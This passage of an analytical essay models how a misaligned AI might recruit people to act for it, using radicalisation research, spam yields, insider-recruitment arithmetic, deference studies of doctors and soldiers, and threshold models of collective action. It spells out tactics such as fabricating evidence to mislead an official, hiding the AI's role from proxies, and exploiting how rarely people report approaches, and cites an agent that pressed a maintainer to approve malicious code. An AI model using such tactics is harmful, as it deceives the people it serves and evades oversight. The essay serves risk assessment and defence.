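| 2 SD | 2,275 | 2,465 | 5,050 |
| 3 SD | 135 | 151 | 415 |
| 4 SD | 3.2 | 3.7 | 13.6 |
| 5 SD | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.17 |

At a cutoff of 4 SD, the open conversation more than quadruples the number of willing people, and the covert persuasion raises it by about 15 per cent. In a population of 100 million, the open conversation adds about 10,500 willing people and the covert persuasion adds about 490. When an act is rarer, a given shift multiplies the number of people who would do it by a larger factor but adds fewer people.

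The calculation assumes that people in the extreme tail shift as much as everyone else, which nobody has tested. An ordinary survey can't identify these people, because on a 0–100 scale with an average of 50 and an SD of 25, someone 4 SD above the average would have to answer 150. The calculation also treats a shift in views on economic policy as if it were a shift in willingness to take a risk, which tends to overstate the number of recruits.

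The result can change greatly if people respond unequally. If 1 per cent of the population moved by 3.4 SD and nobody else moved, the average shift would still be 0.034 SD, but 277 people in 100,000 would be above the 4 SD cutoff, instead of the 3.7 expected if everyone moved equally. If the people near the cutoff didn't move at all, the number would stay at 3.2. The same average effect could therefore produce no additional recruits or raise the total to 87 times what it was before.

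Research on extremist media provides a weak test of the assumption that exposure shifts everyone equally. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, combined the few experiments that exposed people once to material expected to increase their support for political violence. Support rose by 0.08 SD on average (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.19) and by 0.13 SD among people with aggressive personalities (0.01 to 0.25). These estimates are close enough to be consistent with a uniform shift, but most aggressive people are very far from committing political violence. A uniform shift of 0.08 SD would raise the number of people above the 4 SD cutoff by about 40 per cent.

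### The audience for extremist videos

Extremist groups have put propaganda in front of millions of people online, and a few of those people have acted on it. This is the closest real comparison for an AI that recruits from a mass audience. Calculating a yield requires knowing how many people saw the material, how many kept coming back, how many contacted a group and how many acted, and the data get worse at each step.

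Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right content on YouTube at least once in an average month. Far fewer, about 0.05 per cent of users, watched mainly far-right channels when they watched political videos.

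*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a much larger audience. The study recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans for a median of 133 days in 2020, and 6.1 per cent watched at least one video from an extremist channel. The same share of 250 million adults would be about 15 million people, some 45 times the monthly figure. The longer observation period explains part of the gap. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' estimate is also a lower bound, since it leaves out phones and any video whose politics they couldn't label with confidence. An earlier report from Chen and Nyhan's project, cited in *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube recommendations, put the share who watched an extremist channel at 9.2 per cent.

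Because the number of people exposed is uncertain, so is the share who went on to commit violence. If 100 viewers did, that would be 1 in 3,400 people exposed using the monthly count and 1 in 150,000 using the larger one.

In the sample of Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, the median viewer of extremist channels watched them for 0.6 minutes a week, while 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the total viewing time. This group was only about seven people, so the exact share is very uncertain. Just over half of the viewers subscribed to an extremist channel they watched. Hostility towards women, which many participants had reported in a survey two years earlier, predicted how much time they spent watching these channels.

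It is harder to tell whether the videos win people over or just attract those who already agree. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no evidence that YouTube's recommendations systematically lead people to far-right content, and people who watched such content also visited far-right sites elsewhere. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of participants who didn't already subscribe to extremist or milder "alternative" channels followed a recommendation to one. But they studied YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019, and they point out that the most susceptible users may have become radical before then. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments on YouTube, adds that neither study rules out that recommendations play a role in people's first contact with extremist content.

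*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) reached a more worrying conclusion from over 72 million comments. It found that users consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, and that a large percentage of the extreme channels' audience had come from milder ones. However, that percentage tells us little about what share of the mild audience moved on. Suppose a million people watch mild channels, 1,000 of them move on to extreme ones, and another 400 people start with the extreme ones. Then 71 per cent of the extreme audience came from the mild channels, but only 1 in 1,000 of the mild audience moved on.

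In the observational studies that Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed, passive exposure to radical content online had a correlation of 0.24 with support for political violence. If half the people in those studies were exposed, that would correspond to a difference of about 0.49 SD between people who had seen such content and people who had not. In the experiments, the difference was 0.08 SD, about a sixth as much. Years of exposure may have a larger effect than one laboratory session, but selection might also explain much of the gap, because people who already support violence are more likely to look for such content. Most of the observational studies measured exposure and opinions at the same time, so we can't separate the two explanations.

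### Radical opinions and radical acts

Knowing exactly how many people adopt an extreme opinion would not tell us how many become recruits. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids, and a person can be high on one and low on the other. The opinion pyramid ranks people by how extreme their ideas are. The action pyramid has inactive people at the bottom, legal activists above them and terrorists at the top.

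McCauley and Moskalenko justify the separation by claiming that "99 percent of those with radical ideas never act", as quoted by START, an American research consortium on terrorism. They add that many people join in radical action without having radical ideas. The 99 per cent figure is round and depends on what counts as a radical idea, so it is better evidence that action is rare than of exactly how rare.

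Because holding an opinion is different from acting on it, the tail calculation can be wrong in both directions. Most people above a cutoff for opinion will do nothing, so counting them exaggerates the number of recruits. Counting only them also misses people who act out of loyalty to a friend or a wish for status. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, the AI's effect on opinions in the petition experiments didn't predict its effect on signatures.

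Much of the research McCauley and Moskalenko review finds that personal relationships link opinion to action. Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in violent jihad and found that family and friendship ties were key to how they became involved. Some adopted the ideology only after joining. Quintan Wiktorowicz, who studied the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun in 2002, also found that people joined through activists they knew, although some had met those activists only at the group's own events. John Horgan observed that very few of those who marched in Northern Ireland became directly involved with the Provisional IRA.

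A recruiter who only broadcasts a message may therefore change many opinions but gain almost no recruits. This doesn't mean that personal contact turns most people into recruits. Nearly everyone has friends, and Sageman started from people who had already joined. To measure how often personal contact leads to joining, researchers would also need to count the militants' friends who didn't join.

Most research on terrorists has this gap, because it looks back from known cases. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a study of 117 home-grown jihadists whose most common trait was political radicalisation. The study acknowledged that many peaceful Muslims may have the same grievances. Even if every recruit has a trait, it is a poor predictor of recruitment when far more people have it and are never recruited.

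A rare exception compared 58 terrorists with 28 nonviolent radicals who had similar political aims. Both groups distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy. The radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, while peer pressure and codes of honour often played a part in the terrorists' turn to violence. The comparison can suggest why some people with radical opinions become violent and others don't, but a sample of 28 radicals can't show how often such opinions lead to violence.

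### How wide the range of yields is

Islamic State's Twitter campaign shows how much an estimated recruitment rate depends on the denominator. Berger and Morgan (2015), in *The ISIS Twitter Census*, estimated that the group's supporters used at least 46,000 accounts in late 2014 and perhaps as many as 90,000. Some people ran several accounts, and during the count Twitter suspended thousands of accounts while users created thousands of new ones. Many supporters already lived in territory that Islamic State controlled, so a tweet could not have persuaded them to travel there.

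The accounts had about 1,000 followers each, which gives at least 46 million connections between accounts and followers. The number of people who saw the propaganda was probably much lower, since one person could follow dozens of these accounts. Some followers were journalists or intelligence officers. Tens of thousands of foreigners traveled to Syria and Iraq to fight, but nobody knows how many went because of something they had read on Twitter. Every 1,000 who went for that reason would amount to about 2 recruits per 100 supporter accounts, or 2 per 100,000 follower connections.

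The studies of YouTube and radicalisation allow a rough calculation for a different audience. In Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' data, about one in ten people who saw any extremist video belonged to the small group responsible for most of the viewing. The high estimate in the table assumes that everyone in this group holds radical opinions and that 1 in 100 of them acts, in line with McCauley and Moskalenko's figure of 99 per cent who do not. The low estimate assumes that a tenth of the group holds such opinions and that 1 in 1,000 of them acts.

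| Step | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who watch a lot | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Of these, people with radical opinions | All | 1 in 10 |
| Of these, people who act | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Viewers who act | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A hundredfold range is probably too narrow, because only the first line comes from a measurement, and that measurement depends on about seven people. The calculation also includes people who would have acted without seeing a video, and leaves out those who act without radical opinions. People who watch extremist videos mostly went looking for them, whereas chatbot users usually want help with something else. It would therefore be a mistake to apply either yield to a chatbot's billion weekly users and expect between 10,000 and a million recruits.

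### A yield with a known denominator

Spam is one of the few kinds of mass persuasion for which researchers have counted both the messages and the people who acted. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its emails so that they led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Two others, disguised as electronic postcards and April Fool's jokes, tried to get people to run a program that would have infected their computers.

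| Outcome | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted purchases per pharmacy email | 28 of 350 million | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Attempted purchases per visitor to the pharmacy site | 28 of about 10,500 | 1 in 375 |
| Computers that ran the program, per email in the other two campaigns | 541 of about 120 million | 1 in 220,000 |

The yield per visitor is about 33,000 times the yield per email, mainly because so few of the emails were read. In Kanich and colleagues' tests, popular free email services let fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the pharmacy messages into the inbox. An assistant that people use every day faces no such filter, so the yield per email is far too low for it. The yield per visitor is probably too high, because these visitors had chosen to click on an advertisement for medicines.

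Kanich and colleagues also cite an average response rate of 2.15 per cent for direct mail, or about 1 in 47. Responding to a letter isn't always the same as buying, but the rates for these two forms of unsolicited advertising still differ by a factor of more than 250,000. An analyst could therefore find a commercial precedent for assuming either a high or a low yield.

None of these people knowingly took a serious risk for the sender. Someone who buys pills wants the pills, while a recruit may get nothing in return, so an AI's yield could be lower than spam's. But it could also be higher, because an AI can answer questions and may not be a stranger to the person it contacts.

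The malicious program got over 50 times as many responses per email as the pharmacy did, although running it would have harmed the user more than an ordinary purchase would. The campaigns differed in other ways (for example, the program was free), but the figures fit the idea that people are much more likely to do something dangerous when it looks trivial.

### What AI could change

Personal relationships take time, which has limited how many potential recruits a human activist can cultivate. An AI could hold such conversations with millions of people at once and continue each of them for months. Because its conversations could also be much cheaper, an AI could afford a success rate that would be hopeless for a human organisation. Suppose that one in 100,000 sustained conversations produces a recruit. Each recruit would cost $2 million if a human recruiter costs $20 per conversation, $300,000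 at the roughly $3 that a conversation cost through Meta ads, and $1,000 if the AI already has the user's attention and an additional conversation costs one cent in computing.

Some evidence suggests that people become attached to such a system. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long randomised trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked to AI systems that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Participants came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less, and became most attached to systems that sought a relationship only moderately. The trial supports the idea that an AI can form many personal ties at once, but it measured feelings and wellbeing, so it doesn't show that people would take risks for those ties.

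The AI must also try to persuade people to do harmful things. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed leading models to argue for 600 statements, some harmless and others clearly criminal. One category covered undermining human control, such as by telling the user to give the AI full access to a computer system. Many models complied when asked to promote harmful acts. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of cases on the worst topics.

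These results concern models from 2025, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 already argued for the most extreme positions much less often. The models were following instructions, so the test doesn't show that any of them would try to recruit people without being told to. It doesn't measure the yield either, because the users were simulated. Kowal and colleagues used simulated users partly because trying to talk real people into crimes would be unethical, and for the same reason nobody is likely to measure the yield directly.

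People have already acted on a chatbot's behalf, at least in harmless ways. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users who were attached to the model campaigned for its return, which influenced the company's decision to restore it for paying customers within days. But the campaigners risked nothing by complaining, and they may simply have wanted a product they liked, so the episode doesn't establish that a model can recruit people.

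Reports of people who harmed themselves or others after long conversations with chatbots are more serious, but they have the same problem as studies of known terrorists. They cover only the cases that came to light among hundreds of millions of users, and some of those users would have harmed themselves or others anyway. Gausen says researchers still have an immature understanding of the causal links in reported cases involving suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories.

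### What would still limit recruitment

The low cost of chatbot conversations doesn't make it any safer for a recruit to act. A person who sabotages a safeguard can lose their job or go to prison whether a friend or a chatbot talked them into it. Fellow members of a militant group can hide a fugitive and share the danger, which a chatbot can't do.

Approaching more people doesn't solve the problem of detection. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the people an AI approaches would agree to help and 1 in 10,000 would report it. The AI can then expect ten reports for every recruit, however many people it approaches. The chance that the first recruit comes before the first report is

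yield / (yield + reporting rate) = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent

A million approaches would produce about 10 recruits and 100 reports. Companies receive many complaints about strange replies and might overlook one more, but a hundred similar ones would be hard to miss. The odds are much better for an AI whose request looks so ordinary that nobody thinks to report it.

Islamic State's experience on Twitter suggests that the most useful supporters are also the most likely to be detected. Berger and Morgan attribute much of the group's success there to between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts, and Twitter was most likely to suspend accounts that posted a lot and had many followers. The suspensions reduced the group's reach without ending it. Berger and Morgan warn that suspensions could isolate the remaining supporters and so speed up their radicalisation. An AI developer that still controls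 its model has a stronger remedy, because it can change the model or switch it off in every conversation at once.

Recruits from a mass audience are also unreliable and scattered. Some will change their minds before they act, especially if their enthusiasm fades as quickly as opinions did in the persuasion experiments. Most will have no access to anything the AI needs. In the tail calculation, a covert shift of 0.034 SD added about 490 willing people in a population of 100 million. If one person in 1,000 has a job with useful access, and these people are as likely as anyone else to be willing, we would expect about 0.5 additional recruits with access. The shift of 0.36 SD would add about ten, scattered among the country's organisations.

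## Persuading a few people in decisive positions

An AI that recruits from a mass audience finds few people with useful access. It could instead start with people who have that access, such as a minister, a general, a system administrator or an employee of an AI company. Its success would then depend on how those particular people respond, which is hard to predict from the average response of survey participants.

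The average persuasion effect measured in surveys could be too high or too low for any person in a decisive position. Persuasion is harder than in a survey when a general may face a court martial for disobeying an order, or when a minister can ask civil servants whether a claim is true. Persuading a system administrator might not be enough, because a change may need a colleague's approval. But an employee of an AI company may have come to rely on the AI, which makes persuasion easier.

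The AI could also tailor its arguments to these people, although personalisation added only 0.4 scale points in the *Levers* experiments, where the AI knew little about each participant.

### The odds with a few targets

Suppose any one of n people could give the AI what it needs, and each approach independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

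If the AI needs k particular people, every one of them has to agree:

chance that all k agree = p^k

| Chance of persuading each person | At least one of 20 people | Three particular people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 88% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | Over 99.99% | 1 in 8 |

An organisation can therefore greatly change the AI's chance of success without making anyone harder to persuade. Suppose p is 10 per cent and any of 20 administrators can grant access alone. The AI's chance of gaining access is then 88 per cent. It falls to 61 per cent if the organisation requires signatures from any two of the 20, and to 9 per cent if the second signature must come from one designated reviewer outside the group.

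These formulas hold only if one person's response gives no evidence about another's, which is unrealistic when we don't know how persuasive the AI is. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely: the AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each employee, or it can persuade nobody. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one success among 20 people falls from 88 to 49 per cent, while the chance of persuading three particular people rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. Correlation of this kind makes an AI less likely to succeed if it needs at least one person, whoever it is, but more likely to succeed if it needs several specific people.

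The AI and the organisation can also learn between attempts. If an AI starts with a 1 per cent chance of success and gains one percentage point with every refusal, it has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with 10 per cent if it learns nothing. If instead each attempt alerts the organisation and halves the AI's chance next time, its total chance never exceeds 2 per cent, however many people it approaches. Learning favours the AI if people refuse without noticing that anything was wrong, because only the AI then learns from the refusal.

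Detection limits how many attempts an AI gets. If each approach leads to a report with probability r, the chance of one recruit before the first report is p/(p + r), as with a mass audience. An AI that needs m recruits has to succeed in this way m times in a row, so

chance of m recruits before the first report = (p / (p + r))^m

| Success rate (p) | Reporting rate (r) | One recruit before a report | Three recruits before a report |
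|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 75% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% | 97% |

Only the ratio of p to r matters, so halving the reporting rate helps the AI as much as doubling its success rate. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of people to approach. With only 20 people, the 17 per cent in the first row falls to 12 per cent, because the AI may run out of people before anyone agrees or reports it. The formula also overstates the AI's chances by ignoring recruits who later confess, and understates them by ignoring reports that nobody acts on.

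### Advice from a source that is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI would win officials' trust by giving them excellent advice for a long time, rather than persuade them with something like a salesman's pitch. It considers AI systems that outperform people at every task a remote worker can do, and it deliberately assumes the worst about their goals and their willingness to cooperate with each other. Trusting such a system would be in an official's interest, and an official who insisted on checking everything would fall behind rivals who didn't.

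In the essay's main example, an AI wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him that the adviser is secretly undermining him. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent, a think tank's report criticises the adviser's record, and angry constituents email him about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

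The example works because the politician treats related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose he gives the accusation a 1 per cent chance of being true, then receives six reports, each four times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the reports were independent, together they would raise that chance to about 98 per cent. If all six trace back to one source, they count as a single report and should raise it only to about 4 per cent.

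The essay answers the objection that governments will adopt AI slowly by arguing that adoption is well under way. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Others object that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. The essay replies that an AI that knows its user well can usually present a request as good for the user's career or constituents.

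The remaining objection is that someone will expose the lie. According to the essay, the correction may never reach an official whose AI selects and summarises what they read, or the official may treat it as one argument against many. A rival AI could expose the lie only if it was in a position to notice it and had goals that favoured exposing it. An official who saw two AIs disagree might attribute the disagreement to an ordinary mistake or side with one of them.

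*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* concludes that people may have to be constantly vigilant, because an AI needs to succeed only occasionally. If an official checks a random 5 per cent of the AI's claims and every check is reliable, a single lie has a 95 per cent chance of getting through. Ten lies have only a 60 per cent chance of all getting through, so the AI's advantage is greatest when it needs to influence only one decision. But officials presumably check more carefully before dismissing a trusted colleague than before approving a travel plan.

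A reader replied in the comments that human technical advisers already hold a similar position. They exaggerate the threats in their own field, have political biases and influence decisions, but they don't rule and haven't destroyed democracies. The reader expects AI advisers to be much the same, unless events become so hard to follow that leaders can't understand them even with help from advisers who disagree.

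The author answered that an AI would be both an adviser and an executive assistant, and that much of the information a leader receives would pass through it. In the author's view, misaligned human advisers have done limited damage because they could rarely influence many decision-makers, and because leaders still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. The reader accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable systems, but thought this problem should be called deference to competence rather than persuasion.

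The choice of word affects how we should estimate the risk, because a test in which a chatbot argues with a stranger measures persuasion and leaves out most of this deference. If the essay is right, an AI's influence over officials could grow as it gets better at their work, even if its scores in persuasion experiments stay the same. We would then learn more from measuring how much of a minister's information passes through one system than from running more of those experiments. The comparison with human advisers is most reassuring where leaders have several advisers who use different sources. Two of the essay's proposed safeguards aim to keep sources separate in this way: placing rival AIs where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories across a government.

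### How far professionals defer to AI

One medical experiment resembles the trusted-adviser scenario on a small scale. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

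| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. All of them saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't know from this experiment how much those suggestions contributed. According to the review, the figures also shouldn't be applied directly to medical practice, since the AI was simulated.

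Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 per cent. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63 per cent. But these percentages come from a study with only nine readers in all.

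Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They were free to ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received recommendations without errors.

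Deference may be weaker in an ordinary clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined the notes of doctors in a real-world trial and found no detectable sign that they had directly adopted the chatbot's content. However, the trial included no deliberate errors, so it didn't test whether the doctors would catch one.

Soldiers seem more wary than doctors, at least when they can see that lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced this aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) summarises research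 on trust in algorithms, which also finds that people are more cautious when the stakes are higher. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that participants in realistic combat simulations didn't necessarily give the AI's data any weight.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets could then change their answer after receiving advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. They did so a little over half as often as 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told its testing was still under way. The public changed their answer at nearly the same rate in both cases.

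Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI make trust more accurate. But the cadets may have been reluctant to change their answers simply because they were better at the task and had less reason to take advice. They got 77 per cent of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the American military as a whole.

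The cadets' greater trust in tested systems is harder to explain away. It is sensible if the system is honest, but it could be a weakness if an AI performs well in every test and gives bad advice only when it matters. The cadets would trust such an AI more than an untested one, just as the politician in the essay trusts the adviser with the best record.

People can also trust an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, chatting with an AI did change choices and made them less polarised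 on average, although the AI tended to favour what the participant was already inclined to do.

Noticing an AI's bias also doesn't always protect people from it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people divided a budget among four areas of government with the help of a politically biased model. The bias affected their decisions regardless of their own politics, and affected those who recognised it just as much.

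These experiments suggest that persuasion has a high success rate when the advice concerns a difficult judgment and looks like part of the job. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong. If an AI could mislead each of three independent experts at that rate, it would mislead all three about 5 per cent of the time. Experts who see the same suggestion about the same ambiguous image are not independent, so the real figure would probably be higher.

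### Insiders who know they are breaking the rules

The medical results are weak evidence about how many employees would give an outsider a password. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion is trying to do a good job, whereas an employee who gives away a password usually knows they shouldn't.

We can't calculate a success rate from known cases of insider recruitment either. In 2020, a Russian offered a Tesla employee a million dollars to help install malware, and the employee told the company. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia. Such cases become public because somebody reports the approach or investigators catch the recruit, so the known cases leave out people who refuse without reporting it and recruits who are never caught.

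The chance that an AI recruits someone before anyone reports it depends on how many people are recruited, including those never detected, and how many report the approach. People who refuse without reporting it don't affect this chance. Suppose a security service knows of 5 recruits and 20 reports. An AI making similar approaches would then have a 5 in 25, or 20 per cent, chance of getting a recruit before a report. If three more recruits escaped detection for each one the service caught, there would be 20 recruits in total, and the chance would be 20 in 40, or 50 per cent.

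Companies could measure part of this. Many already send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many click and how many report them, which gives p and r for a request that looks harmless. A similar test in which an AI assistant asks for unusual access would be more informative than another survey of political opinions, though it wouldn't measure how many people would knowingly betray their employer.

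The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent under test that pressed a real person, the maintainer of a public software project, to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgment.

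### Backing many people and keeping the winners

An AI that can't win over a particular leader might try to help someone else become one. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that it could support many ambitious people and concentrate on those who make progress. The essay cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte, who gained enough power to direct whole states, as evidence that a superintelligent AI could in principle help someone do the same.

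The essay's argument began as a reply to a friend who believed that the market for power is close to efficient, because capable people already compete for it and few easy opportunities remain. The friend also believed that society adapts in a way software doesn't, since people notice strange events and push back, while a computer may have no defence against a new exploit.

In reply, the essay argues that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one. It also argues that dictators tend to have an unusually strong and explicit desire for power, which suggests that their success wasn't only luck. Like much research on terrorists, this reasoning works backward from people who succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often such ambition leads to power. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions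 fail, so it recommends backing many of them.

A slight advantage is not enough if the AI starts with unknown candidates. Suppose that reaching national power takes five steps and that one candidate in ten succeeds at each, so 1 in 100,000 completes all five. If the AI's help raises the chance at each step to 12 per cent, about 2.5 in 100,000 do. An AI that backed 1,000 beginners would then have about a 2.5 per cent chance of getting any of them into national power.

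The AI's odds are much better if it starts with people who have already risen. If 100 politicians in different countries each have two steps left, the chance that at least one of them reaches the top is 63 per cent without the AI's help and 77 per cent with it. The AI barely has to improve their prospects, because at least one would probably succeed anyway, but it does have to make sure that the winner will act for it.

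That loyalty is the weakest part of the argument. A politician who has reached the top has their own goals and less need of help. The essay cites people with "AI psychosis", some of whom have ruined their lives serving a chatbot persona, as proof that AI can already make people act against their own interests. But it concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and they are not the people who usually win power. It also describes the heads of AI companies as especially susceptible, because they expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they helped create. They may be, but the essay includes no measurements of how they respond to an AI's requests.

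Each additional proxy makes the AI's role harder to keep secret. If each of 100 proxies has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is 37 per cent after one year and 0.7 per cent after five. The AI could avoid this by not telling the proxies that they are working for it, but then they would have no reason to follow its advice when it conflicted with their own plans.

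Rivals could also have AI help. One commenter on the essay points out that the struggle for power is zero-sum, and that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete and power might end up more evenly spread. In the five-step example, equally good help for every candidate would bring the chance at each step back to one in ten. This protection disappears if the candidates all rely on the same AI, because that AI would have advised the winner whoever won.

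## Thresholds in collective action

An AI that sways voters gains roughly in proportion to the number it persuades, and an AI that approaches insiders wins them over one at a time. Strikes, mutinies and mass refusals are less predictable, because people wait to see what others do. Someone who strikes alone may lose their job, but an employer can't easily replace a thousand strikers. The same change of opinion can lead everybody or nobody to act, depending on who is waiting for whom.

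### Two nearly identical crowds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) demonstrates this with an imaginary riot. Each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

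Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is

share acting in the next round = F(share acting now)

where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(x) = x. In the first crowd, that happens only when everyone is rioting. In the second, it already happens at 1 per cent.

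The table adds a third crowd and shows what happens if persuasion makes everyone more willing to act.

| Thresholds of the 100 people | Number who act |
|---|---|
| First crowd: 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to 99 | 100 |
| Second crowd: 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on to 99 | 1 |
| Second crowd after every threshold above 0 falls by 1 | 100 |
| Third crowd: one person at 0 and 99 people at 50 | 1 |
| Third crowd after every threshold above 0 falls by 40 | 1 |

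A small push adds 99 people to the second crowd, while a push forty times as large adds nobody to the third. An analyst who knew the exact average effect of persuasion still could not tell from it which crowd they were dealing with.

The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, but if it is slightly above that, nearly everyone does. An AI that made some people bolder and others more timid could therefore start a riot without changing the average threshold.

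Chance also affects who is present. Suppose 1 per cent of a city's residents have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody who would start a riot, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody who would follow them. About half the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, and even a forecaster who knew the city's thresholds exactly couldn't say in advance which ones.

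Real people are less consistent than this, which can make large groups easier to predict. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated people who occasionally acted before enough others had joined to meet their threshold, or held back after enough had. Thresholds averaged 25, with a standard deviation of 12.2, which is close to Granovetter's tipping point. When people always followed their thresholds, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With a little randomness, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early where the chain would otherwise have stopped.

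Groups of 1,000 reached that point even faster, but groups of ten remained hard to predict. Whether a small security team acts may therefore depend on one person's temperament, while a large workforce that is ready to strike may find someone to start without an AI's help. In that case the AI only makes the strike happen sooner, so its marginal contribution is small. Macy and Evtushenko's model also lets people drop out after joining, which a mutineer can rarely do safely.

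### Who can see whom

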